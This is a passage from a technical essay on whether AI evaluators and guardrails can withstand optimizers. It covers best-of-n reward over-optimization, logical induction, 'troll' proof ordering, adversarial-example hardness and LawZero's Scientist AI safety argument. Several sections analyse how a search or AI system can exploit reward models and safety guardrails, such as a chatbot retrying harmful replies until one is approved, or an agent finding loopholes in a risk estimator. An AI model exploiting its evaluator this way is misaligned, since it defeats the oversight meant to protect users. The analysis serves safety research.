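Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how much over-optimization best-of-n sampling can cause. Let r be the true reward, between 0 and 1, and r̂ the reward model's estimate. Their bounds for a given prompt depend on two quantities:

- ε², the average of (r̂ − r)² over responses from the original language model;
- C, the coverage, which is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over responses y from π*. Here π* is a better policy that serves as a standard of comparison, and π₀ is the original model. C is small if the original model already produces good responses fairly often.

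The regret is the expected true reward of π* minus that of the search. Apart from constants and logarithms, best-of-n sampling has a regret of at most

C/n + √n × ε.

The first term falls as more samples make a good response more likely. The second rises because the reward model's errors may be concentrated on rare responses. With an average squared error of ε², one response in n can have an error as large as √n × ε, and a search over n samples has a good chance of finding it. If ε = 0.01 and C = 8, the bound is lowest at n = 137, where it is about 0.18. At n = 10,000 it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the actual loss grows with √n × ε.

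Their alternative limits how much the search can favour any one response. A parameter κ sets the degree of caution.

1. Draw n responses from the original model and score them.
2. Find a threshold t for which the average of max(0, r̂ − t)/κ over these responses is 1.
3. Draw new responses one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂ − t)/κ, and return the first one accepted.

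The new method can make a response at most about 1/κ + 1 times as likely as it was under the original model. Suppose a bad response has a perfect score and a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model. Best-of-n sampling with 100,000 draws will almost certainly draw the bad response at least once, and will then return either it or another response with the same score. With κ = 0.1, the new method returns the bad response at most about 0.1% of the time, however many samples it draws.

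The method approximates the policy π that maximizes expected reward minus κ times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over responses from π₀. This penalty is stricter than a KL penalty because it grows in proportion to the ratio π/π₀, not to its logarithm. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy that scored above a million one time in a million has a negligible KL divergence but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

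With the best choice of κ, the regret is at most a constant times √C × ε, and in general no method that relies on such a reward model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the example with ε = 0.01 and C = 8, the terms of the bound, without their constants, add up to about 0.08. Unlike the bound for best-of-n sampling, this bound doesn't get worse as n grows. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy stayed essentially stable. The best κ depends on ε and C, which a designer usually doesn't know. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling.

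Huang and colleagues' method has no separate uncertainty estimate for a search to exploit. It treats responses that the original model rarely produces as suspect, and an optimizer can't change that model. But the method's guarantee covers only responses sampled from that model, so it doesn't apply to an attacker like Bukharin and colleagues', which generates its own. The guarantee also gives little protection from errors on common responses. If the original model produced lists 8% of the time and the reward model overrated each by one point, ε would be at least 0.28, and the bound would be nearly as large as the whole range of rewards.

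### An inference gap or a wrong model?

None of these experiments compared an approximate posterior over rewards with the exact one, which is unknown for networks of this size. The gold score shows the proxy's total error on a response. This total includes what Maier and colleagues, writing about trained models in general, describe as errors from a model that is too limited, too little data and imperfect training. The gold score doesn't show what exact inference from the same comparisons would have produced.

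The preference for lists could have either explanation. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so an exact posterior might have been very uncertain about their value. The ensemble's confidence would then be an inference gap. But lists may occur together with features that people prefer, such as thoroughness. If so, exact inference might have favoured lists too, and the fault would lie in the data or the model.

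In theory, the gold score should fall only if something is wrong with the posterior. If the prior and the likelihood were right and inference were exact, choosing the highest posterior mean from more samples could only raise the expected true reward. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble mean led to over-optimization, so it can't have been the exact posterior mean of a correct model. But the likelihood was also wrong. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that people almost never prefer a response that is ten points worse, while Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, presumably including some with large score gaps. Exact inference with that likelihood might have led to over-optimization as well.

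The success of a penalty is equally hard to interpret, because an ensemble's variance can help even if it estimates the posterior variance poorly, as long as it tends to be larger for unfamiliar responses. Huang and colleagues' method improves on best-of-n sampling without any posterior over rewards. A long MCMC run, like the one proposed above for Bayesian neural networks, could help separate the explanations. For a reward model with only a few hundred adjustable weights, researchers could run the same search against the MCMC posterior, an ensemble and a Laplace approximation, all fitted to the same comparisons. Any over-optimization that remained with MCMC would be due to the model or the prior.

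## Can a tractable evaluator be proved robust against every bounded optimizer?

Researchers have mostly tested defences for reward models and inference networks only against particular searches. A proof could also cover searches that nobody has tried, but its guarantee would depend on whether the evaluator or the optimizer is chosen first.

### The order of the quantifiers

Compare two claims:

- For every optimizer, there is an evaluator that it can't exploit.
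- There is an evaluator that no optimizer of a given power can exploit.

The first claim is almost trivial. Suppose the optimizer is a fixed program that outputs a single plan. A designer who knows the program can run it, compute the plan's exact score once, however long that takes, and store the score in the evaluator. The evaluator stays fast, and the program can no longer exploit it. But a different program will output a different plan, so the designer would have to store another score.

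The second claim requires one evaluator that works for all of these programs. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, so the evaluator can't store an answer for each. It also can't rely on its code being secret, because some of these programs will contain a copy of it. Gutfreund and colleagues' attack similarly uses a fast program's own code to make it fail. The attack takes more time than the program it targets, so a proof of the second claim has to specify how much computation the evaluator and the optimizer each have.

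Scoring also becomes circular when the optimizer reacts to scores, because the right score for a plan may depend on which plans the optimizer proposes, and that depends on the scores. Logical induction deals with both problems, but it requires a very large amount of computation.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

An exact Bayesian can't be uncertain about mathematics. If some statement about the digits of π is a theorem, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in the statement as in 1 + 1 = 2. A bounded reasoner will always violate this requirement somewhere. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose. According to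 the classical argument, rational beliefs never permit a Dutch book.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, therefore weaken the requirement. Only bookmakers with limited computing power have to fail. The definition has four parts:

- **Prices.** Each day, the reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language a probability, which serves as the price of a share. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
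- **Proofs.** A separate program, called the deductive process, publishes a growing list of proved sentences.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that decides on day n how many shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. It must do so in time polynomial in n.
- **Exploitation.** A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. "Possible" means consistent with the sentences proved so far.

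Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 11, the trader has risked $5 on ten shares. After that, each new share earns a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the prices.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process has proved that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if it never proves either one individually.

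The main theorem is that, for any deductive process, an algorithm can compute prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. The algorithm combines three procedures:

1. **Limit the losses.** For each trader and each budget of b dollars, scale down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than b.
2. **Combine the traders.** List all polynomial-time traders. On day n, add up the orders of the first n, giving the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The result is a single large trader.
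3. **Set the prices.** Find prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences are true.

The third step works because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. Suppose the large trader trades in only one sentence and buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. It doesn't trade at a price of 0.6. In general, imagine raising each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit.

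Continuity also prevents a paradox with sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would stop it from trading. As the price rises, a continuous trader has to reduce its purchases gradually to zero before it starts to sell, so at some price it does neither.

The algorithm only approximates the fixed point, so it allows the large trader a gain of up to 2^−n dollars on day n, or less than $1 in total. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so if the version of trader k with budget b gained G dollars, the large trader would gain at least 2^(−k−b) × G − 2 dollars. This gain must be less than $1, so G is less than 3 × 2^(k+b).

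The price-setting step only handles a single trader whose orders it can examine, as in the first claim. Combining the traders extends this to all of them at once. The algorithm can stop a trader from profiting without determining whether a sentence is true.

### The price of the guarantee

For trader number 20 with a budget of $1, the limit on gains is about $6.3 million, counted from day 20 because the algorithm ignores the trader until then. If an evaluator repeatedly overrated plans by 0.5, and the trader earned 50 cents by betting against each one, the limit would allow more than 12 million such errors. The real number might be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Even one large error might be unacceptable if the evaluator approves irreversible plans.

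There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for accurate prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin ε, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above 1 − ε if the sentence were provable. To decide whether a sentence is provable, one could search in parallel for a proof and for a price of 1 − ε or less after the day named for some ε. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence stays below some number less than 1. But no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe arbitrary computations.

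The algorithm is also extremely slow. It searches for prices by brute force. With 20 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10^40 possible sets of prices, and the algorithm may have to check each set against a million combinations of true and false sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". So the evaluator that the theorem proves can withstand every polynomial-time trader is not tractable.

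The construction would work equally well with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. One proposal for a narrow subject, untested when it was made, is to use a collection of very fast traders and find approximately stable prices by gradient descent. A guarantee relative to a fixed class of tests is weaker in the same way, because it doesn't rule out errors that no test in the class can detect.

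The theorem also covers only traders that follow a fixed program. This matters for planted instances, where the optimizer starts from a secret. If a program on the list always generates the same secret, the algorithm runs that program and can account for its orders. An optimizer that draws its secret from private random bits is not on the list, so the theorem does not limit its gains.

### Misleading a reasoner with true proofs

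In logical induction, the opponent places bets. An opponent could instead choose the evidence, perhaps by deciding which true theorems to prove to the evaluator and in what order. Abram Demski showed in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) that such an opponent, which he calls a troll, can control a Bayesian's beliefs through this choice alone.

His simplest version, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any computable assignment of probabilities that obeys the rules of propositional logic and gives no theorem of arithmetic a probability of zero. Let x be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

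1. Some theorem y has a conditional probability P(y | x) of at most 1/2. Otherwise, P(· | x) would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence whose negation is a theorem. A program could then use it to separate the two groups, which logicians have proved impossible.
2. The troll proves "x implies y". This is true, because y is a theorem.
3. If x is false, "x implies y" holds automatically, so it had probability 1. If x is true, it had probability P(y | x), which is at most 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the odds of x fall by at least half.

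The troll can then repeat the process with another theorem. If x starts at 50%, ten proofs reduce it to 0.1% or less. To raise the probability, the troll does the same to "not x". As long as x remains undecided, the troll can drive its probability up and down as often as it likes without making a false statement.

Mathematicians know a milder form of this effect. The axiom of choice implies the Banach-Tarski paradox, that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original. Learning this may reduce someone's confidence in the axiom. The troll's proofs similarly reduce the reasoner's confidence in x, even though y is a theorem and so gives no reason to doubt x, because the reasoner hasn't yet recognised that y is a theorem.

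In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski shows that having much more computing power and using it to predict the troll does not protect a related class of computable reasoners, which update on the fact that a sentence is provable. The troll goes through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, and proves that x implies each one. The reasoner may expect each proof with growing confidence, but the small reductions in the odds of x still accumulate. If successive proofs multiplied the odds by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the odds after n proofs would be 1/(n + 1) of their original value.

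To keep the odds above some positive level forever, the reasoner would need to give a positive probability to x and all these implications together. It would then be possible to draw a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic at random from a computable prior with positive probability, which can't happen. So a single simple troll defeats every reasoner in the class, which is worse than having a different troll for each one. A reasoner can escape only by proving the theorems before the troll presents them, in an order the troll doesn't influence.

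Demski's larger concern is that a reasoner's own theorem prover might happen to produce proofs in a misleading order. A reader of the original post replied that a prover could follow each proof of "x implies y" with one of "not x implies y", which would keep the probability within a limited range. This might help a designer who controls the prover, but a hostile source would leave out the second proof. Demski later called the assumptions behind his main class of reasoners "highly questionable" in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, but the simpler version, in which the odds halve, doesn't depend on them.

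### A prior that resists selected proofs

Someone suggested to Demski that the reasoner goes wrong by ignoring how the proofs were selected. If a person shows you coloured balls from a pit, what you should infer about the pit depends on whether they drew the balls at random. Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that accounts for the act of announcing a proof. Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

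The prior is a distribution over sequences of sentences that nature might announce. Each sequence is generated by drawing sentences one after another from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability, and rejecting any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence at step n, it conditions on "the nth announcement is this sentence", instead of only on the sentence being true.

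If nature announces "x implies y", the probability of x can still fall, because a later announcement of "not y" would now refute x. But the next announcement will be x itself with probability at least μ(x). While x is undecided, its probability therefore can't fall below μ(x) or, for the same reason, rise above 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) and μ(not x) are both 1%, no selection of proofs can move the probability of an undecided x outside 1% to 99%.

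The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. If the announcements eventually include all logical truths, the limit is fully consistent. An algorithm can compute the prior to any desired accuracy, because it only needs to check propositional consistency.

The guarantee is weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a value of 1% or more. As a reader commented on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, for any fixed margin, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. If μ(x) is 2^−100, the guarantee hardly restricts an opponent trying to mislead the reasoner about x. Because the reasoner checks only propositional consistency, it may also believe at first that all numbers have a property and that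 7 lacks it. Demski's post proves that beliefs converge, but not that they are accurate in the meantime.

Logical induction also withstands selected proofs, because its theorem holds for any deductive process, and so for any order of proofs that a program can produce. If a troll kept driving a price down to 30 cents and back up to 70, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 40 cents per cycle without increasing its risk. No trader can gain forever, so the swings must eventually stop, but a great many can happen first, as with any other error that the criterion permits.

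### Robust evaluators that nobody can learn

Often a designer doesn't write the evaluator's rules but has an algorithm learn them from examples. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, ask why the resulting classifiers are so easy to mislead with small perturbations. They list four possible explanations:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much data.
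3. There is enough data, but finding one takes too much computing.
4. A good algorithm exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

They argue against the second explanation by bounding the number of examples needed. If one of M candidate classifiers is robust, an algorithm can test each one on the examples and choose the one with the fewest errors under perturbation. If the best candidate makes no errors and the learner is allowed a 1% error rate, the learner needs 100 × ln M examples, up to a constant factor. For 2^1000 candidates, that is about 69,000 examples, which are easy to collect, but no computer could test that many candidates one by one.

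They then construct a task for which the third explanation appears correct. The inputs have d coordinates and look almost like draws from a standard normal distribution. In a few hidden directions, however, the two classes follow different, well-separated distributions that match many of the normal distribution's moments (its mean, its variance and similar averages). A classifier that used the hidden directions could tolerate large perturbations. An extra coordinate reveals the label directly, so learning to classify unperturbed inputs is easy. But its two values are close together, so a small perturbation can swap them.

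The hardness proof covers statistical query algorithms. These algorithms query averages over the data, such as the average of one coordinate in one class, rather than individual examples, and each answer has a small error. Most standard learning methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, which trains most neural networks. Bubeck and colleagues prove that these algorithms need a number of queries exponential in d to learn any robust classifier for the task, even if the answers are exponentially precise. They believe other methods would fail too, but can't prove it.

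*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces this restriction with a cryptographic assumption, so that the result covers every polynomial-time algorithm. The paper begins with the simpler task of telling apart two classes of n-bit strings. One class is random strings, and the other is the outputs of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a random seed of n/2 bits into n bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones.

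With n = 200, there are at most 2^100 outputs among 2^200 strings. Suppose a classifier labels a string an output if it is within ten bit flips of an actual output. It is always right about outputs, even after an attacker flips ten bits. If the attacker flips ten bits of a random string, the classifier is wrong only if the original was within 20 flips of an output, which has a probability of less than 0.2%. A very robust classifier therefore exists, but no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing.

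It would be more worrying for an evaluator if a task had a fast robust classifier that could not be learned. Bubeck and colleagues construct such a task using a generator whose secret key is the pair of prime factors of a large number N. Starting from a seed, the generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo N and outputs whether each root is odd or even. Each string in the second class contains the seed followed by these bits. Anyone who knows the factors can compute the same roots and recognise the string, but without the factors it looks random, under the standard assumption that squares modulo N are hard to recognise.

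The number of examples needed to identify the key is only proportional to its length, but no polynomial-time algorithm can use them to do much better than chance on every key. Adding a coordinate that reveals the label again makes ordinary learning easy and leaves robust learning infeasible. (The short proof shows that a robust classifier exists and that the key makes classification fast, but not clearly that one classifier has both properties. The permitted perturbation is large enough to change the whole seed. Storing the seed in an error-correcting code, which allows recovery after some bits have changed, should fix this.)

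This failure is an inference gap because the examples determine the key, but a bounded learner can't extract it from them. A bounded evaluator's failure to predict a pseudorandom source is the same kind of gap.

Neither construction shows that natural tasks are like this. Bubeck and colleagues note that people classify images robustly, with few errors, which is evidence that good classifiers exist for images. The results also don't apply to a designer who already knows the hidden structure and can build it into the evaluator. They do rule out a general theorem that whenever a fast robust evaluator exists, a fast algorithm can learn one from examples.

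### Errors that exist but are infeasible to find

Computationally hard problems can also protect an evaluator. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) proves that a classifier can be safe from attackers with limited computing power even though damaging perturbations exist. For any classification problem where a classifier errs on a small share α of ordinary inputs, but an attacker can raise that share to a much larger β by changing a few coordinates, there is a related problem with a classifier whose error rate stays at or below α against every bounded attacker but rises to about β against an unbounded one. If α is 1% and β is 50%, changes that cause errors exist for about half of all inputs, but a bounded attacker cannot feasibly find most of them.

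Digital signatures show how such a difference can arise. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone can check it. Suppose the alarm in the fire network signs each report, and the evaluator rejects reports with invalid signatures. An arsonist who changes "alarm" to "no alarm" needs a new signature. A valid one exists, but an arsonist without unlimited computing power can't feasibly find it. The evaluator is fast, and it withstands every bounded attacker who tries to change a report.

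The paper also proves, conversely, that any nontrivial robustness of this kind implies that NP contains hard problems. Roughly, this is because an attacker can easily check whether a small change does damage by running the classifier on the changed input. If every NP problem were easy, the attacker could also find a damaging small change whenever one existed.

This is the strongest kind of positive answer, because one fast evaluator withstands all bounded attackers. But it only protects honest inputs from tampering. In the fire example, the arsonist could still cut the wire, since a missing report needs no signature. An optimizer that proposes plans has an even greater advantage because it writes the whole input. It can truthfully sign its own plan, and the signature proves only who proposed the plan, not that the evaluator scored it correctly.

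### Can an evaluator infer its own errors?

An evaluator might also infer a probability distribution over its own error. Researchers in probabilistic numerics do this for calculations such as integrals, using algorithms that return a distribution over the answer instead of a single number. Garrabrant and colleagues mention probabilistic integration as a tool that, unlike their own method, is immediately practical.

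Suppose a plan's payoff depends on an unknown θ that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The exact score is the average payoff over θ. The evaluator computes the payoff at eleven evenly spaced points and combines these results with prior information about payoffs to estimate the average and the likely error of that estimate.

This works well if the knowledge is reliable. If no payoff can change by more than 2 per unit of θ, weighting each computed value by the share of the range closest to it gives an average that is off by at most 0.05. A designer who rejects all plans with steeper payoffs can rely on this limit whatever the optimizer does. The error estimate also helps the designer decide where to use more computation, because a plan with an uncertain score may be worth evaluating at a hundred points instead of eleven.

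If the evaluator only assumes that payoffs are probably smooth, an optimizer can exploit the assumption. For example, a plan might pay 0.8 almost everywhere but lose 99.2 in an interval of width 0.01 between two of the eleven points where the evaluator computes payoffs. All eleven payoffs are then 0.8. From them, the second inference will produce a score of about 0.8 and, because the values agree so well, a very small expected error. The exact score, however, is 0.8 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.2.

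Correcting a score by its predicted error still leaves some error for the optimizer to exploit, but it helps if large errors become much rarer. Suppose one plan in a thousand has a large error, and the error model misses one in a thousand of those. A random search then needs about a million candidates to find a large remaining error, instead of a thousand without the correction. A gradient-based search may need little extra computation, because it can target the score and the error model together. Feng and colleagues targeted both kinds of inference when they changed a Bayesian network's label and then reduced its uncertainty.

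More computing can improve the error model but can't make it both reliable and informative on every input. Suppose a polynomial-time evaluator reported each conditional probability with a margin of error that was always valid and always smaller than some fixed number below one half. Dagum and Luby's theorem rules out that accuracy unless P = NP, so an evaluator whose margins are always valid must sometimes report margins close to one half or larger, which give almost no information about the probability. An optimizer can't make these margins invalid, but it may be able to find the inputs where they are this wide.

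Logical induction handles its own errors without a separate error model. Its sentences can refer to its own future prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of sentences that a program can generate in polynomial time, today's price approaches the price the algorithm expects to set later. If prices of a certain kind were predictably too high, a trader could sell today and buy back later at the lower price, and these trades would push today's price down. This fits the AI Safety Camp team's guess that further levels of correction don't help.

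However, the property holds only in the limit, and an error that no polynomial-time trader can predict stays in the price. The limitation on calibration that Demski acknowledges in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* also applies here, because an optimizer searching for high scores is likely to propose extreme plans before the traders have seen enough examples to correct the prices.

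## What can a designer do when inference must stay approximate?

A designer can make an evaluator harder to exploit by using fresh draws, spending more computation on each input, requiring certificates, or penalizing disagreement, but each method leaves some errors that a search can find. The designer can also choose a model simple enough for exact inference, use a more pessimistic decision rule, limit the search, or require the optimizer to support its plan with an argument that a weaker judge can check.

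### Models simple enough for exact inference

A designer can keep inference exact by limiting the network's treewidth or by using a probabilistic circuit, which can also handle some distributions whose networks have high treewidth. The best-known kind is the sum-product network, the subject of the survey *Sum-product networks* (2020). It builds a large distribution from small ones using product nodes, which multiply distributions over separate variables, and sum nodes, which take weighted averages of distributions over the same variables.

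Suppose a sum node gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two products. In one product, X1 and X2 are each true with probability 0.9, and in the other, each is true with probability 0.1. Then

P(X1 and X2) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

To find P(X1), we replace each factor for X2 with 1, because the probabilities of its two values add up to 1. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so P(X2 | X1) = P(X1, X2) / P(X1) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. With a hundred variables, the same calculation takes two passes through 200 small distributions instead of a sum over 2^100 combinations. The time depends on the size of the circuit, not on the evidence, so an optimizer can't make inference harder by choosing unusual evidence.

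Even with an exact posterior, computing a plan's exact score can be intractable. The distribution over a hundred independent fair coins has a trivial circuit, but if a plan's utility is 1 when the coins satisfy a given formula and 0 otherwise, scoring the plan requires counting the formula's satisfying assignments. The designer therefore has to restrict the plans' utilities as well as the model, for example by requiring each utility to be a sum of terms that each depend on a few variables.

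The designer must usually simplify the model too. A fast method for turning every belief network into an equivalent circuit would make exact inference fast, which Cooper's theorem rules out unless P = NP. Suppose the designer of the fire network removes the arrow from Tampering to Alarm and gives the alarm its average behaviour. After an alarm without smoke, the simplified network still puts the chance of fire at 5.5%. But if someone then checks for tampering and finds none, the chance rises to 91% in the original network and stays at 5.5% in the simplified one. "Do not call" then scores −276 in the simplified network, compared with about −4,550 in the original. If calling cost 300 instead of 200, not calling would be the better choice under the simplified network.

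This evaluator has no inference gap, but an optimizer can still search for plans that depend on the missing arrow, and the user loses just as much. Removing the inference gap is worthwhile only if the model error this introduces is smaller than the inference error it removes, or easier to find and limit.

Exact inference also doesn't protect the inputs from attack. A neural probabilistic circuit combines a neural network, which recognises features of an input, with a circuit that reasons about them. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) is about attacks on these circuits. If an attack makes the network miss the smoke in a photograph, exact inference gives a 5.5% chance of fire after an alarm instead of 98%.

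A designer can build some of the uncertainty about the model into the circuit. Credal sum-product networks, which the survey cites, allow each weight to lie anywhere within a range. If the weight of the first product above lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability that both variables are true lies between 0.33 and 0.49. A cautious evaluator could use whichever end of that probability range makes the plan look worse. The ranges account for errors in the weights but not for missing connections.

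### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that applies the same caution to whole theories, which are complete probabilistic models of what produces the data. The guardrail should reject an action if the probability of harm under the true theory is too high, but nobody knows which theory is true. Averaging over the posterior can hide a correct theory that has little weight, so the guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives.

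A designer can rank theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible. The designer keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The table shows four invented theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| C | 0.09 | 0.99 | 20% |
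| D | 0.01 | 1.00 | 90% |

With α = 0.05, the rule keeps C, because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, and drops D. The cautious estimate is 20%, while the average over all four theories is 2.8%. If the limit were 5%, averaging would allow the action and the cautious rule would reject it.

Let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the permitted chance of failure. If α is below δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm for any action.

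1. When the data come from the true theory, the expected value of one divided by that theory's posterior never rises over time.
2. A positive quantity with this property has at most a probability δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. So the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.
3. In all other cases, the true theory's posterior stays above α. The running total is never more than 1, so the true theory always passes the test.
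4. The highest estimate in a set that includes the true theory can't be below the true theory's own estimate.

The last step holds for every action at once, so searching a billion actions doesn't weaken the guarantee. Smith and Winkler's theorem shows that disappointment is zero on average, but this bound covers the particular action the optimizer picks.

The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior, and it can make a system overly cautious. If that prior is one in a million and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00000005, so a theory with almost no support can block an action. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions, however much data arrives. For independent observations, they also prove a simpler bound that uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. That bound holds after enough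 observations, but the proof doesn't establish how many are enough.

One experiment tested the guardrails on an agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds. Higher rewards were better, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. When α was close to zero, the cautious guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected nearly every action, so the agent earned little reward. With middling values of α, it did about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Since each rule had a prior of 1/1,024, a 90% guarantee required α to be below about 0.0001, in the range where the guardrail rejected nearly every action.

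The agent in this test favoured high rewards, which pushed it towards explosions. But it didn't search for errors in the guardrail, and there was no inference gap to find. If an approximate posterior misses theory C in the table altogether, and D still fails the test, the cautious estimate falls from 20% to 0.1%. Pessimism over a list of theories doesn't protect against a theory that the approximation left out.

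A designer could correct for a known margin of error. If every approximate posterior is within η of the exact one, the designer can restore the guarantee by keeping every theory whose approximate posterior is at least δP(τ*) − η. But if the prior P(τ*) is 0.001 and δ = 0.05, η must be below 0.00005 for the rule to exclude anything. Dagum and Luby's theorem rules out such accuracy in general, unless P = NP. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. They leave open how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to "find loopholes in the risk estimator".

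### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. A neural network would estimate the posterior by amortized inference, and the estimate would approach the exact posterior as computing power grew. The paper presents the design as an answer to Goodhart's law, because the system would remain uncertain about what people want and act conservatively. According to the paper, the approach still "requires advances in efficient Bayesian machine learning".

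In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, published a formal safety argument for the system's Predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument relies on two design choices. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain people's statements instead of imitating them, and training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world. A guardrail withholds a prediction if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

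Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would still raise the odds of the harm too much behind this guardrail. Group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training increases a band's share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

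If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. The bound holds because dangerous Predictors make up at most C × R of every band, and so at most C × R overall. The safety case therefore depends on R and C being small.

For R, they argue that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The 1% is illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. For C, they argue that training has no signal that would steer it towards the dangerous Predictors.

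Bengio and colleagues' argument is about goals that might arise inside the Predictor. They reply that errors from approximating intractable inference don't give the Predictor a reason to steer the world, and they recommend safety margins and abstention where the errors may be large. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden goals, but it doesn't deal with an outside optimizer. They place adversarial queries, isolated honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on the Predictor outside the theorem's scope.

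Suppose we change the chatbot example so that the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful replies, with no pattern to its errors, and the chatbot can try 1,000 harmful replies at every turn. The chance that the guardrail rejects all 1,000 at a given turn is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The chance that the chatbot gets a harmful reply approved at all 10,000 turns is then about 65%. The chatbot finds these errors by trying many replies, so the Predictor doesn't need a hidden goal for them to occur at every turn. In the theorem's terms, many more Predictors are dangerous when the deployment includes such a chatbot, and R is no longer small.

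The accuracy argument has a similar limit, because an optimizer may find queries on which the Predictor is confident and the exact posterior is not. With enough computing, the chance of encountering such a query at random goes to zero, but an optimizer doesn't choose queries at random.

Another objection is that the Predictor network might contain a hidden optimizer that gives coherent explanations and misleads only on safety questions. Bengio and colleagues answer that such errors would raise the training loss or show up in the explanations, but accept that beliefs the network can't express in words remain a problem. They also say that R and C can't be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The guarantee is also relative to the exact posterior, which may underestimate a danger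 if the data contain too little about it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. An experiment listed on LawZero's research page found that language models can often detect changes to their own internal activations. This may help a model tell training from ordinary use, but it isn't evidence about how closely a network can approximate a posterior.

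### Quantilizers

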